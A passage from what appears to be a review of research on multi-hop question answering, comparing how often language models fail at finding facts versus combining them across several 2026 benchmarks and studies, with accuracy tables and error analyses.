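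The one-hop questions suggest that failure to combine the facts explains only part of the shortfall. With the gold passages, the models averaged about 74% on one-hop questions and 64% on two-hop questions, so they got about a quarter wrong even when there was nothing to combine. If a model failed on each fact independently at that rate, its two-hop accuracy would be about 54%, lower than the measured 64%. That estimate is too low because some faults, such as a second valid answer, affect only the final answer. But it shows that models could get many two-hop questions wrong without failing to combine the facts.

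The drop from one hop to two was also larger for the seven models that answer immediately. It averaged about 12 points for them and 7 points for the seven that reason first.

Some of the remaining errors come from flawed questions. Chemists rated 12 of 120 sampled questions as poor, mostly because the questions had more than one valid answer. Khodadad and colleagues also examined 50 questions that many models had failed. The models chose a wrong item from the text in 61% of cases, and in the other 39% they gave an answer that wasn't in the text and seemed to come from memory.

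The score with perfect evidence is also not an upper limit on what a model can do. Astaraki and colleagues' models did better with stepwise search than with all the gold passages at once. They evidently used nearly the same questions as the other paper, since several models have identical gold-passage scores in both.

### Scoring each step

Another way to locate a failure is to score each step of a question as well as the final answer. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this for 967 closed-book, multiple-choice questions with four steps each. One question asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many three-person committees seven people can form. The answers to the four steps are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael, which was founded in 1933.

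When models could answer all four steps separately, they still got only about 60% of the full questions right if they had to answer immediately. Written reasoning added 21.9 points, because it helps models combine facts they know. It made almost no difference (−0.7 points) when they had got three of the four steps wrong, because it can't supply missing facts.

The models made the most errors on the last step. When they answered immediately, they got it wrong 33.0% of the time using their own earlier answers and about 28.3% of the time when given the correct ones, so most of these errors didn't come from earlier steps. But the high error rate doesn't show that models get worse as a chain goes on, because the last step is often a small combination problem. For example, finding an Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 takes a subtraction and then a lookup.

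You, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *AgenticRAGTracer*, scored systems that have to search. Their 1,305 questions need two to four steps, and the longer ones have shorter versions that show how far a system can get. For a two-fact test, the equivalent is to ask for the first fact alone. The questions are either comparisons or chains, in which each step depends on the one before. These are the percentages of two-step questions answered correctly:

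| Model | Comparison | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.3 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5 | 35.1 |

You et al. attribute GPT-4o's poor results to narrow searches. On two-step chains, it requested an average of 1.9 passages per search, while GPT-5 requested 4.7. But Qwen2.5-7B requested about 4.0 and got the same score as GPT-4o, so more passages alone don't ensure success. Rerunning GPT-4o with five passages per search would test the explanation.

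They also found that failed runs often had the wrong number of steps. On four-step chains, GPT-5 averaged 4.5 steps when it was right and 8.3 when it was wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.2 and 2.8. You et al. trace most failures to a faulty initial plan. In their example, the question asks which team a football player faced when he kicked his sixth career game-winner, but the model plans to look up the first professional team he faced, which is clearly a planning error. Long runs are weaker evidence of a faulty plan, because a system that can't find a passage will keep searching even if its plan is sound. A record of which gold passages each run retrieved would help distinguish planning errors from failed searches.

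### Is search or combination the main bottleneck?

Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, argue that the main problem is reasoning. They tested two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The models received text from KET-RAG, a system that searches a graph of names and relationships. When the 8B model gave a wrong answer, the text it received contained the correct one 73–84% of the time, depending on the dataset. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* concludes instead that the main problem is retrieval, partly because models did much better when given the relevant articles than when relying on retrieved passages.

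The studies disagree partly because they count errors differently. A text can contain the right answer without containing both facts, so Zarrinkia and colleagues repeated their analysis and required every name in the chain to be present. They could then attribute 58.0–78.8% of the 8B model's errors and 46.5–70.9% of the 70B model's errors to reasoning. These figures may still be too high, since two names can appear in a text that never states how they are connected.

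The two sides also classify overlooked evidence differently. If the Tarn ban is in the prompt but the model doesn't notice it, Zarrinkia and colleagues count that as a reasoning failure. Zhang and colleagues, who pointed models to the right documents, would call it a failure to recognise evidence. The control runs avoid this disagreement over labels because they measure overlooked evidence as the drop in performance when distractors are added to the gold passages.

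Search causes a larger share of the errors when the facts are harder to find. Zarrinkia and colleagues searched only the paragraphs supplied with their 500 questions, at most about 5,000 for HotpotQA and 10,000 for MuSiQue. In a corpus of millions, the search would miss more facts and cause more of the errors. Search should also cause more of the errors when a question doesn't name the second item. On comparison questions, a search usually finds both facts, so the remaining errors are more likely to come from reading or combining them.

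With stronger models, search accounts for a larger share of failures because the models make better use of what they find. On HotpotQA questions where the retrieved text contained the answer, the 8B model got 69.6% right and the 70B model got 81.3%. In the formula, $c$ rises while $r$ stays the same, so a perfect search would raise accuracy more. A finding that an 8B model from 2024 mostly fails at reasoning is therefore weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

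Written reasoning has the same effect. The models answered directly in the main comparison by Zarrinkia and colleagues. When the 8B model instead split each question into sub-questions and wrote down the intermediate answers, its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 31.4% to 52.6% with the same retrieved text, and the share of questions it declined to answer fell from 46.0% to 25.2%. So many of its apparent reasoning failures were refusals to answer questions that it could solve by writing out the steps.

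For a strong current model that can reason in writing, finding the facts is probably harder than combining them when the corpus is large and the question gives no hints. GPT-5's results on WebDetective suggest the opposite, but GPT-5 is a 2025 model, it was tested with a tight prompt limit, and some of the chains of facts in the test don't prove their answers.
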